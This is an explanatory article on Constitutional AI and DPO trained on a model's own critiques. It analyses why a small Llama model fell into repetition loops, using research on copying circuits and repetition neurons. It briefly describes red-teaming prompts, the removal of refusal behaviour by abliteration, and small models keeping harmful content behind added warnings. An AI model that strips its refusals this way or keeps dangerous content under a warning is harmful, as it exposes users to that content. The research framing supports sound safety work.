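# How preference optimisation fails when a model trains on its own critiques

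## How a model's own critiques become preference data

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. This gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce target answers token by token. Preference optimisation instead uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

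Preference data require a judgment about which answer in each pair is better. Human raters made these judgments at first, and a typical project needed tens of thousands of judgments. A language model can make them with far less human labour, and it can also write, criticise and rewrite the answers. When it does all of this, most of the training data come from the model itself, and it can learn to imitate flaws in its own writing or judgment.

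### One prompt through Constitutional AI

The best-known procedure of this kind is Constitutional AI. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used it to train assistants of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). People supplied a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples, but they did not label any answers as harmful or harmless.

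The researchers began with an assistant that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. When one of their prompts asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant complied and recommended a fictitious app. The researchers then used a fixed instruction to have the model identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. In its critique, the model said that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers used another fixed instruction to have it rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revision advised against the hack and warned of legal trouble.

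Each principle consists of a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many quite similar, and drew one at random for each step. They ran four steps per prompt, using each revision as the draft for the next critique. The number of principles did not clearly affect the revisions' harmlessness scores. The researchers expected a larger set to give more varied answers, but did not study this quantitatively. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so they included worked examples in the context to prevent this. The procedure covered 182,831 prompts, of which crowdworkers wrote 42,496 and a pretrained model generated the rest.

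Supervised fine-tuning came next. The researchers paired each revision with the original prompt, leaving out the draft, the critique and the instructions. They then trained a fresh pretrained model on these pairs, mixed with the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay useful. A critique therefore affects the new model only through the revision that followed it, and the new model has to produce a revised answer without first writing a draft and a critique.

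For the preference stage, the fine-tuned model answered each harmful prompt twice, normally producing different answers because language models sample their words at random. A separate pretrained language model, the judge, received the conversation, one principle from another set of 16, and the two answers as options A and B. Bai and colleagues recorded the probability the judge gave to each option, not just the winner, so if the judge gave A a probability of 60%, the training target for A was 0.6. They trained a preference model, which assigns a score to any single answer, on these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to write answers with higher scores.

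In the original procedure, the critiques influence the model that writes the two answers, but the judge chooses between those answers in the last stage without using any critiques.

### Three ways to build a pair

Later, smaller projects took a shorter route, using the revision as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) is the usual template. Its team took about 42,600 red-teaming prompts (prompts that people write to provoke bad behaviour) from a public Anthropic dataset, and used half for SFT and half for preference pairs. The principles also came from Anthropic, but the team generated its own worked examples. Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, wrote every draft, critique and revision. The team trained the base version of Mistral 7B, so the critiques came from a closely related model and were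 not strictly its own. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a small project on the forum LessWrong, also paired initial answers with revised ones, using 3,000 red-teaming prompts.

This construction assumes that the rewrite is better than the draft, and no judge checks whether it is. Anything else that rewriting adds will also appear only in the chosen responses. Hugging Face found that revisions could open with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", and it used the worked examples to suppress them. If these phrases had stayed in, they would have distinguished the chosen responses from the rejected ones as clearly as harmlessness did.

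A revision is not on-policy data, even when the same model wrote it. On-policy data are answers that the model in training would itself sample from its training prompts, and it gets only the prompt, while the reviser was also given the draft and the critique. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a related method without critiques. For safety training, its developers compared refusals written by people with refusals sampled from the model using a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. They used the model's own refusals as the chosen answers, presumably with its ordinary replies still as the rejected ones.

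A second construction keeps the judge and has it rank fresh samples, as in the original procedure. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied this to Llama 3-8B, a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Llama wrote both answers in each pair, but the prompts, principles and preference labels all came from outside the model. Zhang dropped the 3% of pairs for which GPT-4o did not clearly choose one answer, often because the two were so similar.

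Developers of new models still use the method in 2026, with more candidates per prompt. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), each SFT model generates several answers to a prompt, and a judge scores them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or from 1 to 5 for safety. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The developers discarded any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because the model would learn from a systematic difference in length.

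Both answers in such a pair are on-policy when training begins. Bai and colleagues suspected that this helps, because the preference data then resemble what the model writes. But even a strong outside judge can only choose between the answers it receives. If the small model ends every answer with the same stock phrase, both options contain the phrase and neither choice selects against it.

In the remaining method, the model also judges its own answers, and the process repeats. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. In each round, the current model wrote four answers to a prompt, then scored each out of five by adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers averaged three scores per answer because single scores varied. They paired the best answer with the worst, discarded ties, trained the model on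 the pairs and repeated the process with the new model. One round used 3,964 pairs and the next used 6,942. Before each score, the model wrote a justification of up to 100 words, which is the closest this method comes to a critique, but only the scores were used to choose the pairs.

Even this loop relies on outside data and models. Yuan and colleagues started it with 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 example evaluations. A fine-tuned version of the model had written the evaluations, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints, and the researchers used its verdicts to decide when to stop training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a fully closed version in theory, where the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already assigns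 to it. The more likely of two answers always wins, so each round moves more probability towards what the model was already likely to write.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies training in repeated rounds as on-policy, since every round draws new answers from the latest model. It does not classify a single pass over a fixed set of pairs this way, because the model changes during training while the answers stay the same.

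In all three constructions, a language model wrote the chosen answer, and that answer deserves the closest inspection. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports, from theory and from experiments on several tasks, that the quality of chosen answers mainly determines the result, while the quality of rejected answers matters comparatively little.

### The DPO loss, the implicit reward and the margin

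Most of these projects train on their pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to maximise reward while staying close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. A constant β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model, so a larger β keeps the model closer to it.

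For any reward function, the model that best meets this objective has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl[\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\ln Z(x)\bigr]$$

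Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the model, π_ref the reference model and ln the natural logarithm. The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone. The standard model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains for each answer is its implicit reward, in which π_θ is the model in training:

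$$\hat r(y)=\beta\,\bigl[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

This is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the model in training than under the reference model. The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen answer, y_w, minus that of the rejected answer, y_l, and the DPO loss depends on nothing else:

$$m=\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\ln\sigma(m)\bigr]$$

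The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. Training reduces the loss by widening the margin.

This example uses β = 0.1 and a pair of invented answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so values in the negative hundreds are normal. The table shows two outcomes of training on the same pair.

| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Implicit reward |
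|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A, chosen | −120 | −118 | +0.2 |
| Outcome A, rejected | −100 | −103 | −0.3 |
| Outcome B, chosen | −120 | −125 | −0.5 |
| Outcome B, rejected | −100 | −110 | −1.0 |

Before training, the margin was zero and the loss was 0.69. Both outcomes have a margin of 0.5, so the formula gives them the same loss, about 0.47. In outcome A, the chosen answer has become about seven times more probable. In outcome B, it has become about 150 times less probable, but the loss is the same because the rejected answer's probability fell by an even larger factor.

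The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each training step, raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair's weight in the gradient depends on its margin. A pair with a margin of zero gets a weight of 0.5, the pair in the table gets 0.38, and a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round gets more than 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

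### Why small projects choose DPO

Anthropic's procedure ended with a preference model and reinforcement learning, for which the usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that AI feedback makes labels cheaper but does not reduce the resources needed for this training. According to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, the classic pipeline keeps four models in memory, while DPO keeps only two. PPO must also generate new answers throughout training, whereas DPO trains on an existing dataset.

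DPO requires no reward-model training and no sampling during training, which can decide whether a single researcher is able to run the experiment at all. Zhang chose DPO for these reasons in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a solo course project from 2026 that followed up the earlier study. The project still used eight Nvidia H100 processors, and Zhang computed the reference model's log-probabilities once in advance to save memory. *Contextual Constitutional AI* also aimed to avoid the overhead of a preference model.

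DPO's lack of a separate reward model is a drawback when training on self-generated data. Xiao and colleagues report that a separate reward model can smooth over noisy labels, while DPO fits the given pairs closely, is highly sensitive to noise and does worse on prompts unlike those in training. The standard DPO loss also takes only a winner and a loser, whereas Bai and colleagues got much better results from the judge's probabilities than from all-or-nothing labels. When they had the judge reason step by step, it became overconfident, so they restricted its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A small project that replaces this stage with DPO and a plain choice of A or B loses both the reward model's smoothing and the judge's probabilities, and uses a weaker model to write the answers.

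### Three things that go by the name of collapse

When such a project goes wrong, researchers tend to say that the model collapsed. *Position* (2025), a paper about the term "model collapse", examined 28 prominent publications and found at least eight definitions, some of them in conflict within a single work. *Context Collapse* (2026) restates the eight, which include an outright fall in performance, a variance that shrinks towards zero over training rounds, and the disappearance of particular kinds of real data from the model's output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging what happens in a single chain of training rounds, because averages over many chains are of little use to developers who can run only one. In its experiment, diversity vanishes within a single chain. Three distinct events matter for preference training on self-generated data, and they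 need different measurements.

In a **repetition loop**, the model repeats a phrase or sentence within one output until generation is cut off. Zhang's Llama 3-8B did this with polite closing lines, and Zhang called it model collapse although the model had gone through the procedure only once. The fault is visible in a single answer, and a program that counts repeated phrases can find it.

**Diversity loss** is a narrowing of the range of answers across samples or prompts. Bai and colleagues noticed it when they trained their models for too long. The assistant told people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most red-teaming prompts, whatever the prompt was about. Each reply may read well alone, so the problem is visible only when many are compared. Repeated answers to a single prompt can narrow in the same way, and Rafailov and colleagues give preventing this as one reason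 to keep a model close to its reference model.

**Likelihood displacement** happens when the chosen answer becomes less probable during preference training even though the margin grows, as in outcome B in the table. It may not be visible in any text. The training log of Hugging Face's *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI* shows a large displacement. The company trained this model with DPO on its draft-and-revision pairs and a general preference dataset. Between the first logged evaluation and the end of training, the average margin rose from 0.01 to 4.67, while the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −196 to −295. The margin grew because the average for the rejected answers fell further, from −184 to −330.

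These averages combine both datasets, so we can't tell from them how far the revisions alone were displaced. They also hide a lot of variation. A pair with a margin of 4.67 would have a loss below 0.01, but the average loss at the end was 0.63 because the model still ranked about a third of the pairs the wrong way round, and some of those errors were large. The company nevertheless found no evidence of a significant loss of helpfulness in its DPO models, and its Constitutional AI model avoided undesirable content on all ten red-teaming prompts in a small informal test. In Zhang's 2026 run, by contrast, the average implicit reward of the chosen answers rose from 0.03 to 0.47, so those answers became more probable than they had been under the reference model. This rules out displacement on average in that run, but finding out whether the finished model writes without loops requires examining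 its outputs.

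## How repeated sign-offs in the training data became endless loops

Zhang found repetition loops in a Llama 3-8B model trained in three stages. The model needed conversational training before it could criticise its own answers, so Zhang first fine-tuned it on Alpaca-GPT4, a public set of instructions with answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The fine-tuned model then answered red-teaming prompts from Anthropic's public dataset, criticised its answers and revised them.

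In one of these prompts, a user remarks on the nerve it takes to rob a bank and asks for the most effective robbers who got away with it. The model replied with a list that began with John Dillinger. In its critique, the model found nothing offensive in the list but noted that the user's wording came close to admiring the criminals. The instruction for the revision was to write a version without harmful content that also "politely addresses any problematic assumptions from the human". The revision began by discussing how serious crime is and how it affects society.

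Zhang ran one critique and one revision per prompt, where Bai and colleagues had run four, and collected 11,000 conversations. In the second stage, Zhang used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the revisions from 10,000 of these conversations. The resulting model answered each harmful prompt twice, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. After removing the pairs GPT-4o could not decide between, Zhang had about 6,000 pairs left and used 5,000 of them for the last stage, DPO.

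### Safer answers and weaker follow-ups

Zhang compared the final model with the one that had seen only Alpaca-GPT4.

| | Alpaca-GPT4 baseline | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on HeX-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, turn 1 | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, turn 2 | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

HeX-PHI is a set of harmful requests, and an attack succeeds when the model complies. The attack success rate fell by 29 percentage points, or 40.8% of its starting value. This figure appears under MT-Bench in the abstract but under HeX-PHI in the results table. MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary two-turn conversations, which a judge model scores out of ten.

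About four-fifths of the points lost on MT-Bench were lost in the second turn. Zhang attributes the lower scores to the model's refusals of toxic questions, which is hard to reconcile with a benchmark that mostly asks for help with writing, reasoning, maths and code. The loops are another possible cause. The model's first answer is still in the context when it writes its second, so a first answer that ended in twenty goodbyes could make the second worse. Zhang did not score looping and normal conversations separately, so this remains a guess.

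The attack success rate would probably not reflect the loops, since a refusal followed by endless pleasantries is still a refusal. The scores also don't separate the effects of fine-tuning on revisions from those of DPO. The table's "SFT Llama" baseline is the Alpaca-GPT4 model, not the one fine-tuned on revisions, and the paper gives no scores for that intermediate model. The gain in safety and the loss in helpfulness could therefore each come from the revisions, from DPO or from both.

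### The emoji diagnosis

The looping output that Zhang prints contains an invitation to ask further questions, thanks for using the chatbot and a wish for a great day, with smileys. The sequence then repeats with slight changes, as "questions" becomes "inquiries" and an offer of help replaces the thanks.

Zhang traced the fault to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. Zhang thinks the model overfitted to these, treating a quirk of its training examples as a general rule. It then repeated whole sentences in the same way, because a model of this size has difficulty telling emojis from meaningful text. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model did not have this problem, which Zhang attributes to its greater capacity. The abstract also suggests that self-improvement is an emergent property, one that appears only in larger models.

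The diagnosis is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Zhang reports "instances" of looping without a rate, so the fault could affect one answer in five or one in five hundred. Zhang also doesn't count the emojis or sign-offs in the revisions. Zhang blames supervised fine-tuning, but doesn't report whether the model already looped before DPO. Sampling a few hundred answers from each checkpoint would have settled that with little compute. Retraining on clean revisions would have been a more direct test, but Zhang left the cleaning to future research.

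The claim about emergence has even less evidence behind it. Testing it would require training models of several sizes with the same recipe, but Zhang trained only one size. The comparison with Anthropic's model doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Anthropic also used a different starting model, many more prompts, a broader mix of training answers and reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Hugging Face put Mistral 7B, which is slightly smaller than Llama 3-8B, through a similar procedure and reported no collapse. However, the revisions came from a separately tuned model, and the team had already suppressed one stock phrase.

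A more ordinary fault can produce the same loops. A model stops writing when it generates a special end-of-text token, and it learns when to do this only if its training targets include that token. Fine-tuning scripts sometimes exclude the token by accident because they treat it as padding, the filler that brings short examples up to a common length. The resulting model keeps writing after it finishes an answer, and after a goodbye it usually writes another goodbye. Zhang does not report how the training script handled this token or which decoding settings produced the loops.

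### From a polite instruction to a stock ending

The revision instruction is the best clue to where the sign-offs came from, but nobody measured its effect, so the explanation here is inference. Anthropic's red-teaming prompts cover many subjects, but the reviser works from a small set of instructions, and the one in Zhang's example includes a request for politeness. Revision also removes much of the prompt-specific detail, such as the robbers' names. A warning, an offer of help and a friendly close fit almost any harmful question, so the revisions probably resemble one another more than the drafts did.

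Supervised fine-tuning then drops the instruction. The new model is trained only on a question about bank robbers and a polite answer, so it learns to answer similar questions the same way. Nothing later in the pipeline removes this behaviour, because GPT-4o can't select against an ending that both answers share.

The stage before the critiques may also have contributed. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) measured how training on one kind of answer changes the probability of other kinds. For the models they tested, all of ChatGPT's answers counted as very similar, even when their meanings differed. They suggest that a language model has characteristic idioms that work like a fingerprint. Since GPT-4 wrote all the answers in Alpaca-GPT4, Zhang's Llama had probably picked up GPT-4's writing habits before it revised anything.

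### How one ending reaches every prompt

An answer to one question also affects how the model answers others. Ren and Sutherland break this influence down for a single training step. Let x_u be the prompt in that step, y_u its target answer and x_o any other prompt. For the simple case of a one-token answer y, the change in the model's prediction on the other prompt is approximately

$$\Delta\ln\pi(y\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

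The learning rate η sets the step size. G is the model's current prediction for the training prompt minus the target, so it is large when the prediction is far off and shrinks as the model learns. K measures how similar the two inputs are to the model, meaning how much a parameter change that affects one also affects the other. A converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in log-probability, and depends only on the current predictions for x_o. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training.

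Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, because the two shapes look alike, but hardly changes its predictions for images that look nothing like a 4. For longer answers, the same decomposition applies to each token, and the input includes the part of the answer already written. Questions about robbing banks and stealing wifi have little in common, but polite refusals to both may end with almost the same lines, so K should be large just where the sign-off begins. This last point is inferred from their formula and is not one of their results.

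Their experiments used two families of small models, Pythia (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (0.5 and 1.8 billion). They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 preferred answers from one of two public datasets, one of them Anthropic's. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of answers other than the target for 500 of the prompts. Rephrased versions of the target and good answers to questions outside the training set became slightly more probable at first, then less probable. Random strings of words became less probable from the start.

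By contrast, good answers to other questions in the training set kept becoming more probable after the wrong question throughout, though more slowly than the right answer did. Ren and Sutherland suggest this explains why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another, or keep using similar simple phrases. The part about phrases is a hypothesis, because they measured the probability of whole answers and did not count phrases in generated text. It fits Zhang's case well, because training on each of the thousands of revisions that share a closing line makes that line more probable.

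Once the model predicts the sign-off about as often as it appears in the data, the pushes that raise its probability and those that lower it roughly cancel. Spreading can therefore explain why a sign-off turns up after every harmful prompt, but not why the model writes it again and again in a single answer. Ren and Sutherland link such repetition mainly to preference training, where a squeezing effect can move probability towards phrases that are already likely.

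### More repetition in the data, more in the output

Repetition within the training texts is the more direct suspect. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured it with a score called rep-2, the share of adjacent word pairs that are not unique:

$$\text{rep-2}=1-\frac{\text{number of distinct word pairs}}{\text{total number of word pairs}}$$

"Have a great day have a great day" contains seven pairs of adjacent words, three of which repeat earlier pairs, so its score is 43%. A third copy raises this to 64%. A row of six identical emojis, with each emoji counted as a word, scores 80%.

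Li and colleagues took five datasets, including Wikipedia articles, legal texts and scientific papers, and sorted each by this score. They cut the sorted data into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. The models amplified the repetition more than tenfold. They all used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and is the setting most prone to loops.

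The parts could have differed in other ways, such as subject matter, so Li and colleagues also ran an intervention. While training on complete datasets, they randomly stopped the model from attending to repeated word sequences. On Wikipedia text, this reduced the output's rep-2 score from 47% to 10%, compared with 4% for human writing. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 38%. This is strong evidence that repetition in the data causes much of the repetition in the output. However, the intervention also made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22 to 28.

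One of Li and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closest to Zhang's situation. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on three sets of instructions and answers. Alpaca-GPT4 reuses the instructions from Alpaca, and the researchers built the more repetitive set from Wikipedia text.

| Fine-tuning data | rep-2 of the data | rep-2 of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia set | 9.7% | 42% |
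| Wikipedia set | 10.3% | 54% |

A difference of about four percentage points in the data went with one of 27 points in the output, in a model nearly the size of Zhang's. Alpaca and the Wikipedia set also differ in style and content, so repetition may not account for the whole gap. The Wikipedia set contains ordinary repetition, such as names and technical terms, and none of these experiments involved emojis or sign-offs. Still, the results suggest that a moderately repetitive set of revisions could undo much of the benefit that Zhang's model got from Alpaca-GPT4.

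Ordinary repetition has this effect because copying earlier text often gives the correct prediction. Li and colleagues examined 300 cases of repeated word pairs in Wikipedia text. About half served a grammatical purpose, a quarter concerned the subject of the article, and the rest arose because there are few other ways to express the idea. When the researchers hid the earlier mention of a subject-related phrase, the model became noticeably worse at predicting the later one. Hiding earlier grammatical phrases made little difference. The model had learned that phrases tied to the topic are likely to recur and can be predicted by copying.

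### Why each repeat makes the next more likely

A model that has learned to copy is at risk of looping as soon as it repeats a sentence once. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this by pasting up to 100 copies of a sentence into a model's context and recording the probability it assigned to each token of the next copy. The model had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia text, in which only 0.02% of sentences immediately repeat the one before.

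With one earlier copy of a sentence in the context, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probability kept rising with each further copy until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It appeared even with sentences of random words, but was stronger for sentences that had a higher probability to begin with. Their probability rose faster and levelled off at a high value after a few copies.

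A fine-tuned model gives a stock sign-off about as high a probability as any sentence it can write, and high-probability sentences reinforce themselves fastest when repeated. If the revisions taught Llama to end every refusal with a sign-off, they taught it to write this kind of sentence where no new content follows that could break the pattern. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a similar loop in software that draws diagrams of banking code, where the model repeated the diagram's closing statements until it hit the token limit.

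An invented example shows how much the rising probability matters. If the chance of another sign-off were 50% after each one, ten more in a row would occur in about 0.1% of answers. If the chance started at 50%, rose to 80%, 95% and then 99%, and stayed there, ten more in a row would occur in about 35% of answers. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so once another sign-off is the most likely continuation at every step, the model will keep writing sign-offs until something outside the model stops it.

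Very few bad examples may be enough to teach a model to loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find a path through a graph. Each step in the example paths either moved towards the goal or jumped back to the start. In one version, they replaced 0.1% of the examples with paths that only went back and forth. Networks trained on this version behaved normally at first, but once they had looped a few times, their probability of jumping back climbed towards 100%. Without the bad examples, it stayed roughly constant.

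In a training set the size of Zhang's, 0.1% would be ten revisions. Graph puzzles are very different from chat answers, and Pipis and colleagues had to retrain these networks after a reader found a padding error in their code. The error changed some details, including the strength of this effect in a related experiment, but not the main conclusions. Still, a few long repeats in the training data may leave the start of an answer unchanged and affect it only after a loop has begun, so a check of the first hundred words would miss the effect.

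Li and colleagues think that self-reinforcement is a by-product of repetitive training data. The model learns to copy from the data, they argue, and greedy decoding turns the copying into a loop. They found a milder version of self-reinforcement in normal text, where the second mention of a subject-related word is usually more probable than the first. The GPT-2 model they had trained without access to repeated words sometimes repeated a phrase, but it did not fall into endless loops.

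### The circuits that do the copying

Researchers have found parts of the network that carry out this copying. The best understood is the induction circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes for a model with two layers. Given the sequence A B C A B, the circuit predicts C. It uses attention heads, the components that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, so C's position is marked with B. When the model reaches the second B, a head in the second layer finds that mark and copies C. After one "have a great day", the same operation would supply "great" when the model next writes "have a". Larger models do this in more complicated ways.

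Copying circuits like these seem to take part in a loop after it has started. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared two ways of getting Pythia models to write the same repeated text. In one, the models used greedy decoding to continue the opening of a human-written sentence, and 82% of the 16,000 openings led to repetition. In the other, the prompt already contained the repeated passage twice, which encourages copying.

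In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two attention heads favoured the repeated token in both conditions. After human-written openings, they became strongly active only at the second cycle, once the context contained enough repetition to copy, and then faded. The model's confidence in the repeated text was high from the start, and many other heads each contributed a little. With the copying prompt, its confidence started low, and some heads counteracted the repetition. Mahaut and Franzon conclude that different mechanisms can produce the same loop, separately or together. For Zhang's model, this would mean that fine-tuning produced the first extra sign-off and copying circuits then continued the loop, although nobody has examined that model's internal workings.

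Zhang's account also needs to explain why repeated emojis would lead to repeated sentences, and work on individual neurons offers a possible reason. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, compared the activity of four models just before and just after they began to repeat themselves. A few neurons became active in the repeated part, and their activity grew as the loop continued. When the researchers activated these neurons partway through a text, the model finished its sentence and then began to copy earlier ones. The neurons seem to promote copying regardless of the text's subject. If training on rows of emojis strengthened such neurons, the model could well start repeating sentences too. This would be simple to test, but Zhang's paper doesn't report such a test.

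*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports similar "repetition features", internal patterns of activity that cause repetition when researchers switch them on. One of the three models it studied was Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Zhang's model. So Llama 3-8B probably already had features that could cause looping before anyone trained it on revisions.

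These neurons explain only part of the problem. Switching them off removed up to 25% of the repetitive texts, or 35% with the best settings. Their relation to induction heads is also unclear. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which the neurons often amplify the signal from induction heads. Hiraoka and Inui found that the two partly corresponded in Google's Gemma, but not strongly in Pythia or Llama.

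### How much model size explains

Zhang is right that smaller models are more prone to loops. Pipis and colleagues gave competition maths problems to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3, a small model, looped in 30%, although the larger model whose answers it had trained on looped in only 4%.

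They attribute part of this to what a small model fails to learn. Suppose the right next step is different in every situation and the model can't tell n possible steps apart, while one easy option, such as restating a fact, is always available. If the easy option is the next step in a fraction p of the training examples, the model gives each of the other steps a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy option gets 0.30 and the right step 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the easy option every time, even though the right step follows in 70% of the training examples. In their graph task, networks trained on the hard version got stuck in such loops, and the loops almost disappeared on an easier version.

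This explanation suits a hard maths problem better than the end of a refusal, where the right step is to stop. In the same experiments, most of the ordinary chat models looped much less than the reasoning models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looped on some problems even though it had not trained on its own critiques as Zhang's model had. Without a loop rate for Zhang's baseline, the Alpaca-GPT4 model, we can't tell how many of Zhang's loops were new.

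Size alone does not remove the problem either. Li and colleagues measured repetition across OPT, a family of models from Meta. Repetition fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, which is smaller than Llama 3-8B, and then fell by less and less. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, still wrote highly repetitive text under greedy decoding. Anthropic's model is smaller, at 52 billion parameters, so its size is unlikely to be the whole reason for its clean endings.

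Models of similar size can differ too. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started 17 pretrained models from random pairs of tokens and had each repeatedly add its most likely next token, with only the last two tokens as context. Pythia models often ended up repeating a line break indefinitely. GPT-Neo models of similar size, trained on the same text, often reached the line break too but did not keep repeating it. Using a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated text made no difference. As Vera Zúñiga stresses, this can't overturn Li and colleagues' intervention, and even nine tokens of prompt change the result considerably, so it is weak evidence about a chat model's answers. But it does suggest that something besides size and training text affects whether a model leaves a repeated token.

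## When the critic misses the fault or rewards the style

The sign-offs in Zhang's revisions escaped the critique as well as the judge, because the critique dealt with the draft, before the revision existed.

If a critique misses a fault, the revision will probably keep it, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to reproduce it. If the project also pairs the revision with the draft, both answers contain the fault, and DPO trains the model on whatever else changed, such as a politer tone. A critique that objects to something harmless can lead to a worse revision, which leaves the better answer labelled as rejected. A judge's mistake swaps the chosen and rejected labels. Random swaps mostly weaken the training signal, but a consistent preference for some feature, such as length, skews many pairs in the same direction, and the loss rewards that feature in the same way as the quality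 that the principles describe.

### What small models miss in their own answers

Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested the critique step on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse by suppressing a single direction in their internal activity (abliteration), so that any gain in safety would come from the critique. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts from the HarmBench test set, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

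| Model | Effect of revision on harm | Why some revisions stayed harmful |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Large reduction, to zero in several categories | Sometimes missed the harm, sometimes only added warnings |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Large reduction | Often saw the harm, but added warnings and kept the content |
| Gemma-2-9B | Limited reduction | Mostly missed the harm |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Limited reduction | Mostly missed the harm |

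Some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Chacón Menke and Phan mention this alongside the weak results for Gemma and Qwen, but don't say how often it happened or how much worse the revisions became.

No model was trained on the revisions, so the effect on a finished model is an inference. Llama's warnings seem to cause the most trouble in draft-and-revision pairs. If both answers contain the same dangerous instructions and only the chosen one has a warning, DPO trains the model to add warnings. When the critic misses a harm, the two answers could be almost identical, so the damage at the DPO stage may be smaller, but supervised fine-tuning still trains the model on a harmful answer.

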